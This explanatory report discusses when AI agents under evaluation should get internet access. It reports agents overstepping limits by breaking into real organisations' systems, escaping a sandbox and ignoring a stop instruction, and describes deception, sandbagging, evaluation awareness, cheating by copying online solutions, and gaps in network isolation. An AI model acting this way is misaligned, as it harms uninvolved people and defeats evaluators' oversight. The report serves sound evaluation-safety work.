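# Internet access for AI agents under evaluation: when to permit it and how to justify it

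## What does internet access mean in a test of an AI agent?

An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps using tools, such as a command line or a web browser. Developers and outside evaluators test agents to find out what they can do, and a good part of that testing concerns hacking. For a hacking test, the evaluator may build a cyber range, a simulated network of computers that imitates a real organisation's, and ask the agent to break into it. Before the agent starts, the evaluator must decide whether the agent's machine can also reach the live internet.

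Without internet access, an agent cannot look up a manual or download a tool as a human attacker could, so it may do worse in the test than it would outside it. With access, it may find the solution online, or act against people and companies that have no part in the test. Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, each disclosed that agents under test had acted against real people or systems. In its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI committed to granting internet access only where someone has justified it.

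### The parts of a test

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and a run is one attempt by one agent at one task. The AISI exercise that went wrong in July 2026 consisted of 122 runs by seven models on two cyber ranges. In a capture-the-flag task, a common type of hacking test, the evaluator hides a piece of data, the flag, on a practice system, and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tasks that give the agent a fictional scenario and a goal but no prescribed method.

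Two pieces of software surround the model. The harness gives it instructions and tools and records what it does. The sandbox is an isolated computing environment where the model's commands run, so that a bad command does no damage elsewhere. In August 2025, AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* described how its open-source framework, Inspect, runs the harness outside the sandbox and sends commands in. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, also separates the two on its platform, Hawk. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, the harness is trusted and has an open internet connection because it has to call the model and install packages. The sandbox is untrusted, holds no key to the model and starts with no route to the internet. So when an evaluator calls a test "offline", they mean that the sandbox is offline. Another part of the set-up still has to reach the model, which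 often runs on its developer's servers.

The Inspect toolkit divides isolation into three axes: tooling (which tools the model may use, and whether it may run code), host (whether it can escape or compromise the machine hosting the sandbox) and network (what it can contact). A sandbox can be strict on one axis and open on another. In July 2026 AISI ran its agents in virtual machines, which separated them from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out, but the network was open. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that this lack of any network sandboxing surprised him more than anything else in the report.

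Evaluators leave so much open for the sake of elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance so that the test does not underestimate it. For the same reason, they often test with reduced safeguards, turning off the developer's classifiers (automatic filters that detect and block misuse). The models in Anthropic's incidents ran without the classifiers that protect its public products, though they kept their safety training. AISI also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its agents did. Without those filters, the network boundary and the model's own restraint are the main protections left against an attack on a stranger's server.

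### From no connection to open access

Internet access comes in degrees, and evaluation software tends to offer a few presets. *Network Policy*, from the documentation of Harbor, another framework for testing agents, lists three (public, allowlist and no network), while a finer scale has five levels of access.

| Access | What the agent can read | What it can change outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
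| Model API only | Files in the sandbox and the model's replies | Nothing, if the isolation holds |
| Local copies | The same, plus stored software packages, manuals or archived web pages | Nothing, if the isolation holds |
| Allowlist | Live content on the sites that the evaluator names | Whatever those sites let a visitor post or upload, unless a further rule forbids it |
| Read-only browsing | Public web pages in general | Little by design, though a request can still carry data out |
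| Open access | Anything a person with a connection could reach | Anything such a person could do: register accounts, send messages, publish code, attack servers |

The API in the first row is the interface through which software sends requests to a model. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, published in April 2026, describes an experiment in which researchers put an open-source agent named OpenClaw in a sandbox and at first blocked all outside traffic except through internal relays to language models. OpenClaw needed the relays because its own software ran inside the sandbox. When the harness calls the model from outside, as at METR, the sandbox doesn't need that connection.

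An allowlist specifies the only addresses that the sandbox may contact. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the documentation for the company's Codex coding agent, describes a ready-made allowlist of about seventy sites from which programmers commonly download code. The list includes GitHub, where programmers share and review code, and PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, but people can also publish on both sites. In the 2026 incidents, one agent offered malicious code to a real project on GitHub and another uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. An allowlist that included both sites would not necessarily have stopped either agent, although the second also needed an email account, which a short allowlist might have prevented it from getting. METR warns of the same gap in one of its own types of sandbox, where the list of permitted hosts does not prevent uploads to a package index.

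Read-only access restricts the types of web request an agent can make. It allows GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which are used to request information from a server, and blocks POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE, which normally submit or change something. OpenAI offers it as an extra setting in Codex. METR's newer proxy applies it to hosts on the allowlist, with an exception that lets an agent copy a code repository from GitHub but not send changes back. METR points out that the rule doesn't limit what an agent writes into the address it requests or what a server does on receiving a GET request. An agent could reveal a password by requesting a page whose address contains it.

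The order of the table is approximate because an allowlist restricts where a request goes, while a read-only rule restricts what kind of request it is. An agent that may fetch any public page but submit nothing can read far more than an agent with full use of GitHub alone, but it has less ability to affect other people. Evaluators can also combine the two limits.

An agent's ability to write to the internet matters more for harm to outsiders than its ability to read from it. Reading a public page doesn't change the page, though it may spoil the test if the page holds the solution, and it may bring hostile instructions into the sandbox. OpenAI gives the example of a bug report with a hidden command that makes a coding agent send part of its work to an attacker's server. Even then, the damage occurs when the agent sends the data, and a read-only rule would block the command because it is a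 POST request. The four behaviours that AISI singled out as most significant in its own incident all involved writing: proposing malicious code under invented identities, sending messages and files to real people, planting instructions for other AI systems, and leaving public notes for other agents on the same task.

Reading alone can be a breach when a system's owner never meant to expose it. One of Anthropic's models got into a company's application by reading credentials from an exposed debug page and by SQL injection, a technique that slips database commands into input the application accepts. On many sites, both steps need only GET requests, which read-only access allows. Read-only browsing of the whole web is much safer than open access when an agent is writing software, but much less reassuring when its task is to break into something.

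An agent whose sandbox is offline can still get web content through web search and page-fetching tools that run on the model provider's servers. METR makes these tools a separate permission in its strictest setting.

### Granted, left open or broken out

The incidents of summer 2026 looked alike in the headlines, but the agents had come by their connections in different ways.

AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, and no sandbox failed. It wanted the test to reflect what a capable human attacker could do, and the agents needed to download tools. In its technical report, which Willison quotes, the institute calls internet access "a deliberate part of AISI's evaluation configuration".

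At Anthropic, the internet connection was a mistake. The prompt described the test to Claude, the company's model, as a simulation without internet access. But the test environment, run by the outside firm Irregular, had a live connection because the two companies had misunderstood each other. Neither noticed until late July, when Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six, the earliest from April, in which Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. For much of that time, the models believed these organisations were part of the exercise, as the prompt had given them reason to.

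According to Anthropic's summary of OpenAI's 21 July disclosure, OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to leave an isolated test environment, then reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for machine-learning models and datasets. Nobody had granted that access or left it open by mistake.

A duty to justify internet access applies directly only to the AISI case, because it is the only one in which an evaluator decided to give the agent access. Anthropic and Irregular needed someone to check whether the sandbox was as closed as described in the prompt, and OpenAI needed stronger isolation. Making offline testing the default would have changed nothing at Anthropic, where everyone believed the tests were already offline.

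Even when evaluators give an agent internet access deliberately, there is still the question of what it may do with that access. The scope of a run is the set of targets, actions and networks that the evaluators have authorised. AISI opened the connection so that agents could fetch tools, and did not expect them to use it on real people. It had not told them to stay away from outsiders or to avoid social engineering (manipulating people into helping an attack), because such instructions had not seemed necessary with earlier models. Much of what the agents did over this authorised connection was therefore out of scope.

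### Practice before July 2026

Most of what we know about earlier practice comes from the evaluators themselves, and their accounts do not quite match. AISI says that open internet access was standard in its cyber testing, and that it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. The agents with the most aggressive tasks therefore had the widest access. This made some sense, since attackers have internet access and a test of attacking ability should allow for that. AISI also says that its configuration, with the internet on and the classifiers off, had been "common practice in frontier AI evaluations".

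Like AISI, Anthropic reduced safeguards for the models in its three incidents, but it says that most of its cyber evaluations run without an internet connection and that the model is told this in the prompt. It began these evaluations in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and added harder tests as its models improved. Because evaluators have made different choices, open access looks more like one evaluator's approach than a settled custom of the field.

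In METR's *Bounty*, a call for test tasks that the organisation marked as out of date in March 2024, every task came with a file that specified the agent's access, with "no internet, HTTP-get only, full internet" as the examples. METR had three preferences that a task writer could not easily satisfy together. It preferred tasks that an agent could do without the live internet, using local copies of documentation or sites archived on a particular date, because a task becomes easier once somebody posts a solution. It also wanted no "artificial restrictions", because a dangerous agent in the real world would be able to go online. Finally, it wanted environments in which the model could do nothing with real-world consequences.

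METR's current rule is stricter. Sandboxes on Hawk have no internet access unless someone opts in, and in cyber evaluations the agent must not reach the public internet unless the terms of the engagement explicitly include it. The documentation is undated, so the rule may predate the incidents or be a response to them.

Controls short of full isolation were also normal, because many tests cannot run without outside access. AISI wrote in April 2026 that many of its evaluations need services it does not control, because an agent may have to browse documentation, work with code repositories, use third-party tools or face hostile content on the web. When AISI released its sandboxing toolkit in August 2025, it complained, among other things, that existing sandboxes could cut an agent off from the internet entirely. The toolkit left senior responsible owners and technical leads to decide the degree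 of isolation case by case. AISI also helped the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, METR and the evaluation group Apollo Research adopt the tools, though they can run with or without network access.

AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable in cyber tests of earlier generations of models, when the main worry was that an agent might accidentally damage infrastructure. By its own account, it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models grew more capable.

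## What does a test miss when the agent is offline?

AISI left the network open in its cyber tests because a test of a dangerous capability should measure what an attacker or an ordinary user could do with a model. Those people have the internet, so a test without it may understate the risk. Irregular defended a version of this argument in *Addressing Recent Incidents* in August 2026, after agents in its test environment had broken into real companies' systems. The argument is reasonable, but it treats internet access as all or nothing. Much of what an agent needs from the internet is text and software that an evaluator could copy.

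### The realism argument, step by step

METR's 2024 guidelines on elicitation give three reasons for testing a model at its best rather than as the developer supplies it. Somebody might steal the model or retrain it. Even if nobody can, the users of a popular model will try prompts and tools that the evaluator never thought of. A developer could also have adjusted the model to fail the tasks in the test, which is less likely to work when the evaluator tries hard to make the model succeed. METR therefore wanted agents to have the best tools available, and it expected developers to build agents with better browsing tools than its own. It called these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", since it had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

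This reasoning applies to tests that inform a decision about risk. A test that only compares how well two models exploit one kind of bug loses little by sealing both in identical sandboxes. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* similarly notes that even expert-level capture-the-flag tasks test skills in isolation, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. To imitate such an attack, AISI built The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours.

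A missing tool or manual can distort a long test more than a short one, because an agent that gets stuck early never reaches the later steps. AISI saw an agent get stuck this way in another range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on operational technology (the systems that control physical equipment). Mythos Preview did not complete the range, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so AISI could not conclude that the model was bad at attacking operational technology.

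Real attackers have internet access, as the argument's second step says, but they also face defenders. AISI's ranges contain no active defenders, and agents face no penalty for setting off security alerts. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in three of its ten attempts, but AISI would not say whether it could attack a well-defended system. An agent tested offline in an undefended network has both an unrealistic handicap and an unrealistic advantage, and its score alone doesn't show which matters more.

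There is also a limit to how far an evaluator can copy an attacker's use of the internet. Attackers read manuals and download tools, but they also invent identities and write to their victims, as AISI's agents did in July 2026. Judged only on realism, the agents imitated an attack well. Realism can justify giving an agent the tools and reading material an attacker would use, but letting it contact the people an attacker would target needs some other justification.

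### What the agent needs the connection for

Evaluators want internet access for four purposes: letting the agent download tools and documentation, letting it look up recent information, setting it tasks about the web itself, and seeing how it treats real people and services. Only the last inherently requires the live internet, since the internet's content is usually enough for the others.

Software packages and manuals are files, so copies inside the sandbox usually work as well as the originals. But it is hard to know in advance which ones to copy, especially when the task lets the agent choose its method.

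METR's guidelines suggest a way to deal with this afterwards. They class some failures as "spurious", meaning the cause is easy to fix and has little to do with the model's ability. Examples include a missing resource, a software library that is no longer available, and a sandbox that is stricter than the evaluator intended. The evaluator should fix the problem and rerun the task, patch it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. This procedure would suit an offline test well, though METR did not write it to settle whether agents should be online. Evaluators could read the failed runs, find where an agent tried to use something that was missing, add it and try again.

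That takes time, and commercial evaluators may not have much. Irregular says it runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, typically within 48 to 72 hours. With an open connection, an evaluator on that schedule doesn't have to predict what each agent will need.

Some tools can't be copied because they exist only as a service on someone else's computer. One such tool appears in a set of cases Anthropic published in October 2026. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, Claude Mythos Preview was using a scientific analysis tool on a university's server when it encountered an error. The agent then found a vulnerability in a script and used it to run commands on the server. It needed a live connection to use the tool, and that connection also let it break into the server.

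Recent knowledge is easier to supply. An attacker can read about vulnerabilities made public after a model's training data ends, but so can an offline agent that has a fresh copy of the relevant pages. METR's guidelines recommend putting generally useful facts that the model lacks, such as the current date, into the prompt, but they treat ignorance of task-specific facts as a real limitation of the model. That penalizes an offline agent for not knowing facts that a person with a search engine might find in a minute. METR also lists guessing instead of looking something up as a separate weakness, which an evaluator cannot observe in a sandbox with nothing to look up. The agent needs something to search, though not necessarily the live web.

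OpenAI has adopted this approach for training. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes the company's 23 October announcement that its frontier models now train in an "offline world", a cached copy of the web. OpenAI says they can "still learn to browse, search, and use applications" there. It also considers the live internet unnecessary for "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The company has a commercial reason to get this right, because it sells agents that browse the web and operate applications. Still, this is a developer's judgement about its own methods, and "most" leaves room for evaluations that need a live connection.

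Some tasks about the web are easier to reproduce offline than others. When AISI tests how an agent responds to hostile web content, it could in principle write the hostile page itself. It would then know exactly which instruction the agent should ignore, and it could show every model the same page. Research tasks can similarly use archived pages. Interaction is harder to reproduce, because a copied page cannot by itself process a login or respond to a form as the original site would. The live web isn't always a fair test of these skills either, because a website may detect a bot and block the agent, which METR counts as a flaw in the task.

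The Tribune reports that Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations in October. It moved some public evaluations offline and discontinued others, losing those tests entirely.

Anthropic's October cases also show what evaluators can learn from agents on the live web. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form after being told to stop before submitting it. In another run, a model sent the police a tip containing invented information, but a spam check blocked it. Other models used access tokens to retrieve information that websites charge for, or used link-shortening services to get around the limits on their own internet tools. AISI made a similar point about its July incident, which was the first time it had seen autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

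These discoveries about how models behave came from connected agents, but the evaluators had not designed the runs to find them. A test designed to observe such behaviour would make strangers, including whoever reads tips for the police, into test subjects without their consent. For many of these acts, a staged version would be enough. A dummy form records an unauthorised submission just as well as a real one. A real form also shows that the agent was willing to do this to an actual person, but only if the agent believed the person was real.

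### How much an offline agent loses

Running the same agents on the same tasks with and without internet access would measure the loss directly. Neither Irregular's post nor AISI's public account of its incident includes such a comparison. They give a plausible reason to expect lower scores offline, but no estimate of how much lower. Evaluators therefore cannot yet weigh the risks of internet access in cyber tasks against the size of its benefit.

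*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents in simulated networks, provides indirect evidence by giving agents different amounts of information about their targets. In the web exploitation tasks, where agents attack a web application, the first level of hints included the addresses of the vulnerable pages. On the benchmark's most generous measure, these hints raised the average success rate over three attempts by 12.12%, and a further level added only 3.33%. GPT-5.5, working through OpenAI's Codex agent, gained more than the average from the first hints, with its success rate on a single attempt rising from 19.09% to 36.36%.

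The pattern was different in the post-exploitation tasks, which begin after an attacker has gained a foothold in a network. A map of the network made no difference on average, but adding hints about specific vulnerabilities raised the success rate by 13.42%.

A lack of information can hold an agent back considerably, but a web search can supply only some kinds of information. It would not reveal the address of a vulnerable page inside a private practice network. It might turn up details of a known vulnerability, which is closer to what helped in the post-exploitation tasks. Even there, the benchmark supplied hints that fitted its tasks, whereas an agent searching the web must find the right page and recognise that it is relevant. The gains from hints are therefore not a measure of the gains from internet access.

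A direct comparison of online and offline scores could also mislead, because an agent may score higher online by finding the answers. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), a run that captured 19 of 27 flags did not count because the agent had retrieved public solutions. The best verified result was 14 flags.

AISI has better evidence about another cause of underestimation, limits on an agent's computing power. It sets these limits in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. In The Last Ones, agents kept making progress as their token budgets grew to the maximum of 100 million, and AISI expected Mythos Preview to improve further with a larger budget. With 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

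In July 2026, AISI warned that low-budget tests could lead developers and policymakers to underestimate what models can do. "The most informative evaluations may be expensive", it wrote in a briefing summarised in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An agent with unrestricted internet access may therefore still look weaker than it is if its budget is small. Raising the budget costs money but, unlike open access, does not put outsiders at risk. A larger budget might also make up for some of what an offline agent lacks, since an agent that cannot download a tool can sometimes write one.

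### Empty networks and evaluation awareness

An offline sandbox may also affect a test by making the model think it is being tested. This belief, right or wrong, is called evaluation awareness. It might lead the model to behave better than usual, or to deliberately underperform so that it appears less capable, which is called sandbagging. AISI points out that removing every identifying detail from a sandbox may not prevent evaluation awareness, because an empty environment is itself a sign of a test. A machine with no outside connection looks unlike most work computers. A fake internet could look wrong in other ways, for example if every news site stopped updating on the same day.

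The agent in AISI's OpenClaw experiment found many other clues. It found AISI's name in network settings and security certificates, and worked out an employee's full name from a username in the sandbox's configuration. With a single request to the system that supplied its language models, it obtained more than a thousand model names, which it used to reconstruct a timeline of AISI's research. It concluded that it was inside a sandboxed evaluation partly from how it was deployed and partly from what it already knew about AISI's work.

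Connecting that sandbox to the internet would not have removed any of these clues, and it could have added some, because an agent that learns its operator's name can then look the operator up. When AISI used a relay to hide its internal addresses, OpenClaw bypassed it, connected to services directly and read AISI's domain name from their certificates. The researchers had told the agent to find out all it could, so it may have discovered more than it would notice during an ordinary task. They did not measure whether the discovery changed the agent's behaviour on a task, or whether a live connection would have made it less suspicious. AISI says that it and others have studied such changes in behaviour, but this experiment gives no figure that an evaluator could weigh against the risks of access.

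An agent's awareness that it is being tested matters more in a propensity test than in a capability test. In a capability test, evaluators often tell the agent that the task is an exercise, and this does no harm unless the agent responds by sandbagging. A propensity test measures what a model tends to do, so the evaluator wants to know how the agent acts when it believes the situation is real.

An agent with a live connection may still fail to recognise that the websites it reaches are real. In the incidents involving Irregular, agents with live connections took real websites for part of the simulation. OpenAI gave the same explanation for its own model's attack on a real website, in the statement quoted by Willison (2026), in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*. Believing that it was all a test seems to have made the agents bolder, whereas the worry about observation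 is that agents will behave better when they think they are being watched. The incidents don't show how strong this effect was, because they include no matching runs in which the agents knew that the sites were real. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

AISI has mixed evidence on what the agents believed and says it cannot yet be certain when they understood that their actions were real. An evaluator who gives an agent internet access to make a test convincing could therefore harm real people while the agent still thinks it is in a simulation.

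### Irregular's case for controlled access

Irregular makes the most direct public case for access. Its post says that controlled internet access is "at times critical" for realistic evaluations, and that without it "threat scenarios lose fidelity". Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, argued in August that the industry has an obligation to find out what its models can do. In Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), he says this means bringing a model "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". He and others proposed controlled access for certain models, which is more modest than AISI's practice of leaving the network open.

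Unnamed industry executives made the same argument in Calcalist's *The Israeli startup testing the limits of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta’s models*. They said that a real attacker uses every available tool, and that a test that denies the model access to realistic environments "does not represent reality". Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, told Insurance Journal that models are already being tested on the internet, intentionally or not, and "the damage is done". His argument is weaker because past damage is a poor reason to risk more.

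TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) replied that Irregular is "not a disinterested party", since its own misconfigurations had let the models out. If realistic testing requires the internet, an accidental connection looks more like mishandling a necessary tool than a basic failure. Irregular also has a business to protect, which Calcalist reports became profitable in 2025 after several large contracts with AI developers. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was less forgiving, describing keeping models off the internet during tests as a matter of "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

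Irregular's interest is a reason to check its argument, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. METR was recommending the best available tools two years before these incidents. A stronger objection is that Irregular and its customers had meant the tests to run offline, so they evidently thought those tests could be useful without a connection.

One scenario asked the model to help a malicious employee reach a company's production database, and the instructions gave the target's internal addresses. Some models attacked a real website instead. Irregular concluded that this unplanned test of live access revealed nothing notable about the models' capabilities, because the site was poorly protected and most frontier models could have broken into it.

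Irregular has since acted more cautiously than its argument would suggest. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the company had cut off internet access for the models it tests and would not restore it until it had a new way to contain them. Irregular has promised a white paper on how to run such evaluations safely, which could explain what "controlled" access would involve. As of 3 November 2026, it had not announced a publication date, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

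## How can internet access spoil a test result?

Internet access can make a test more realistic but its result less accurate. An agent may find the solutions online, as one did in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. An evaluator can catch this by reading the transcript, the record of what the agent wrote and did. Some other effects are harder to spot. The web changes between runs, an agent may work out who is testing it, and whatever one agent posts online may help later agents.

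### Finding the answers online

Researchers often publish a benchmark together with its answers so that others can check and reuse it. An agent with web search may then find the answer to the question it is working on. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) named this problem search-time contamination. Ordinary data contamination happens when test questions end up in a model's training data, so it can't affect a benchmark newer than the model. Search-time contamination can affect any benchmark whose answers are online on the day of the test.

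The team, from the data company Scale AI, ran three of Perplexity's search agents on three sets of questions. The hardest was Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions written by experts in over a hundred subjects. The team counted a question as contaminated when the agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face. This happened with about 3.4% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and between 1.9% and 4.2% in GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. In one case, the agent worked out its own answer, then replaced it with the one in the dataset.

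On Humanity's Last Exam, the agents did better on the contaminated questions than on the rest, but those questions might have been easier. To check, the team blocked Hugging Face and reran them, and accuracy fell by about 15%. That drop applies only to the contaminated questions, which were about 3% of the total, so the effect on a full score is at most about half a percentage point. A November 2025 post by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, cited the 15% figure as though it applied to the models' overall performance.

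Answers may also have come from sites other than Hugging Face. When Han and colleagues limited searches to pages dated before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell. Later pages therefore seem to have helped, but the experiment does not show whether they contained answers or only explained the subject. The filter could also let through pages with no recorded date.

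Contamination can be much more common in a field where test questions circulate widely. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied medical exam questions, which revision websites and forums often copy. They mainly tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba, and used another model to judge whether the pages it opened gave away the answer. The agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, which come from Indian medical entrance exams. Its own answer was right 19% of the time when it found such a page and 79% of the time one step later. The real jump is probably smaller, because the researchers counted the agent as wrong whenever it had not yet given an answer. Finding the question without its answer did not reliably help.

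Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination can raise a score by up to 4%, based on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The figure appears to be the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.83%) and its score on those for which its searches returned no benchmark-related page (20.78%). But the researchers counted only three questions for which the agent came across the answer, and these could have added at most two percentage points. The rest of the difference may be because the questions with and without benchmark-related pages were not equally hard.

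An agent may also find answers to questions it could have answered without searching. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened a page with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another set of medical exam questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without it.

Hacking tests have the same weakness. Cybench draws its tasks from past capture-the-flag competitions, and competitors and organisers often post write-ups afterwards that explain how to solve each challenge. CAISI searched its old transcripts with an AI tool and had people check the successful cases the tool found. GPT-5 had solved Cybench challenges three times by using online write-ups or flags, and OpenAI's earlier o3 had done so once. In SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real bugs that programmers have since fixed, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the code. CAISI had left the internet on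 for that benchmark so that agents could install software.

These were a handful of cases among hundreds of tasks, though the tool may have missed others. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model sometimes tried to get around the limits of AISI's hacking tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Those rates include other kinds of cheating, such as attacks on systems outside the task, so they don't show how often a model searched for solutions, but AISI lists such searches among the common methods.

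Answers can leak to agents even without internet access. CAISI also found that agents had taken a Cybench flag from a configuration file that somebody had accidentally left accessible to them.

### When looking something up is fair

Whether a search spoils a test depends on what the evaluator wants to learn from the result. CAISI calls it "solution contamination" when an agent relies on information that the evaluator did not intend it to have and that it would lack in the real situation. For example, a programmer fixing a new bug can read the manual but not a future version of the software in which the bug is already fixed.

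By this standard, a result can be invalid even if the agent broke no explicit rule. CAISI argues that validity depends on the evaluator's intent, because a test solved in an unintended way may no longer measure what the evaluator thinks it does. Such solutions also make comparisons unfair, since a model that keeps to the spirit of the task may score lower than one that doesn't.

The same search can therefore be fair in one test and unfair in another. Suppose a practice server runs software with a published vulnerability. An evaluator who wants to know what an unskilled attacker could do with the model's help should let the agent look up a published method of attack, because the attacker could do the same. But if the test is whether the model can discover vulnerabilities by itself, the published method gives away the answer. Looking up the flag from an old competition is unfair in both tests,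 because a real target does not come with a published solution.

Some benchmarks, such as BrowseComp, test how well agents answer questions by searching the web, so banning searches would make no sense. Finding a page that lists the benchmark's answers is still cheating. Han and colleagues recommend this kind of benchmark for agents with web access because older question sets were not designed to measure search ability. SimpleQA questions, for instance, can be answered without knowledge from after 2023.

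### Separating research from copying

When an agent's score rises with web access, evaluators can review transcripts to see how much of the gain comes from copying. Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks offline and 55 of the same 100 with web access.

Reviewers read the transcripts of the 55 successful runs and find ten in which the agent opened a page with the solution and used it. Counting those ten as failures would give a score of 45%, which is too harsh because the agent might have solved some of the tasks anyway. The evaluators therefore block those pages and run the ten tasks again, and the agent solves five of them.

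| Condition | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Offline | 40 |
| Online, before review | 55 |
| Online, counting all ten copied solutions as failures | 45 |
| Online, after rerunning those ten tasks without the leaked pages | 50 |

The corrected score is 50%. Of the 15-point gain, five points came from copying and ten from legitimate research, though some of those ten could be luck, since an agent rarely solves exactly the same tasks in two runs. Running each task several times, both offline and online, would show how much the score varies by chance.

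Anthropic has corrected scores both by rerunning the affected questions and by marking the answers wrong. In a revised system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's test results, Anthropic said that an improved detection system had flagged 11 unintended solutions in a BrowseComp test with several agents working together. When Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those questions, eight of the answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, only five of 11 answers remained correct, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. In the single-agent tests, Anthropic marked the newly discovered cases as wrong, three for Opus and nine for Sonnet.

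Web search raised Tongyi DeepResearch's MedMCQA score from 72% to 87%, and the part of that gain due to leaked answers can also be estimated roughly. Wang and colleagues found that the agent came across the answers to 24% of the questions and got about 95% of those right. If it would otherwise have matched its offline average of 72% on them, the leaks account for about five of the 15 points. This estimate is probably too high unless those questions were harder than average, because the agent would have found some of the same answers through legitimate research.

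All these corrections depend on reviewers noticing the copying. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss rare cheating and that reading every transcript by hand can take too long, so it recommends AI tools to help review them. Automated checks can also miss cases, as Anthropic's first detection system did.

Asking the agent is not a reliable alternative. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models described those attempts as wrong less than half of the time. AISI manually reviews transcripts for its published capability evaluations and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated the results. Manual review slows testing and cannot always rescue a result. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

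### A different web for every run

Other researchers should be able to repeat a test under the same conditions, but nobody can stop the live web from changing. One question in the BFCL Web Search benchmark asks for the headmistress of a certain school as of April 2025. If the school has since replaced her, its current website could lead an agent to a name that doesn't match the answer key.

*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared live and stored web pages as part of a study with more than 400,000 runs, covering 15 models and seven benchmarks. The comparison tested two models on each of two benchmarks that rely on web research, and all four scored higher with the stored pages.

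| Benchmark | Model | Score on the live web | Score with stored pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Web Search | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5% | 59.0% |
| BFCL Web Search | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.0% | 78.5% |
| MultiAgentBench Research | Llama 3.1 70B | 26.3% | 33.3% |
| MultiAgentBench Research | GPT-4o mini | 30.6% | 68.3% |

Judging from the transcripts, agents seem to have failed because some reference pages had become unavailable, some websites returned empty or garbled text to automated visitors, and search tools used up the agents' token budgets on advertisements and other clutter. Such failures can be mistaken for poor reasoning.

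But the study doesn't show how many failures were due to the live web. Zhu and colleagues sorted failed runs into six categories, including faulty reasoning, invalid tool calls and running out of time, none of which covers problems with the web itself. If an agent failed because a page was out of date, the failure could be classified as a "reasoning deficit".

The stored pages differed from the live web in content as well as stability. The researchers took them from the benchmarks' own reference sources, so the offline agents searched a small collection chosen for these questions. This probably made the task easier, and the researchers warn against treating the gaps as the causal effect of an unstable web.

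The harness can also affect the result. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to find the answer to the headmistress question in the benchmark's original harness, stopping after three of its 20 permitted steps. It found the right answer when run in the researchers' own harness with the same search tools on the live web.

These results are compatible with the argument that an offline agent is at a disadvantage in a hacking test, because here the offline agents had the material they needed. But they show that connected agents can score lower as well as higher, which complicates comparisons between models tested at different times. A model tested in October faces a different web from one tested in March, and that web may have more pages about the benchmark. Han and colleagues point out that publishing the logs of agents' searches can also spread test questions. A later model could therefore score higher without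 being more capable.

### Agents that identify their evaluator

An agent that knows who is testing it could adapt its behaviour more precisely than one that only suspects it is being tested. Hiding the evaluator's name is difficult. In the OpenClaw experiment, AISI tried to strengthen the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found new ways to recover information such as the institute's name.

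An agent with a live internet connection and the evaluator's name could read the evaluator's published reports and perhaps find the test itself. It could learn which behaviours the evaluator looks for and avoid them, or deliberately score just below a level the evaluator considers dangerous. OpenClaw did none of this, and the experiment doesn't show how often an agent would try it during an ordinary test.

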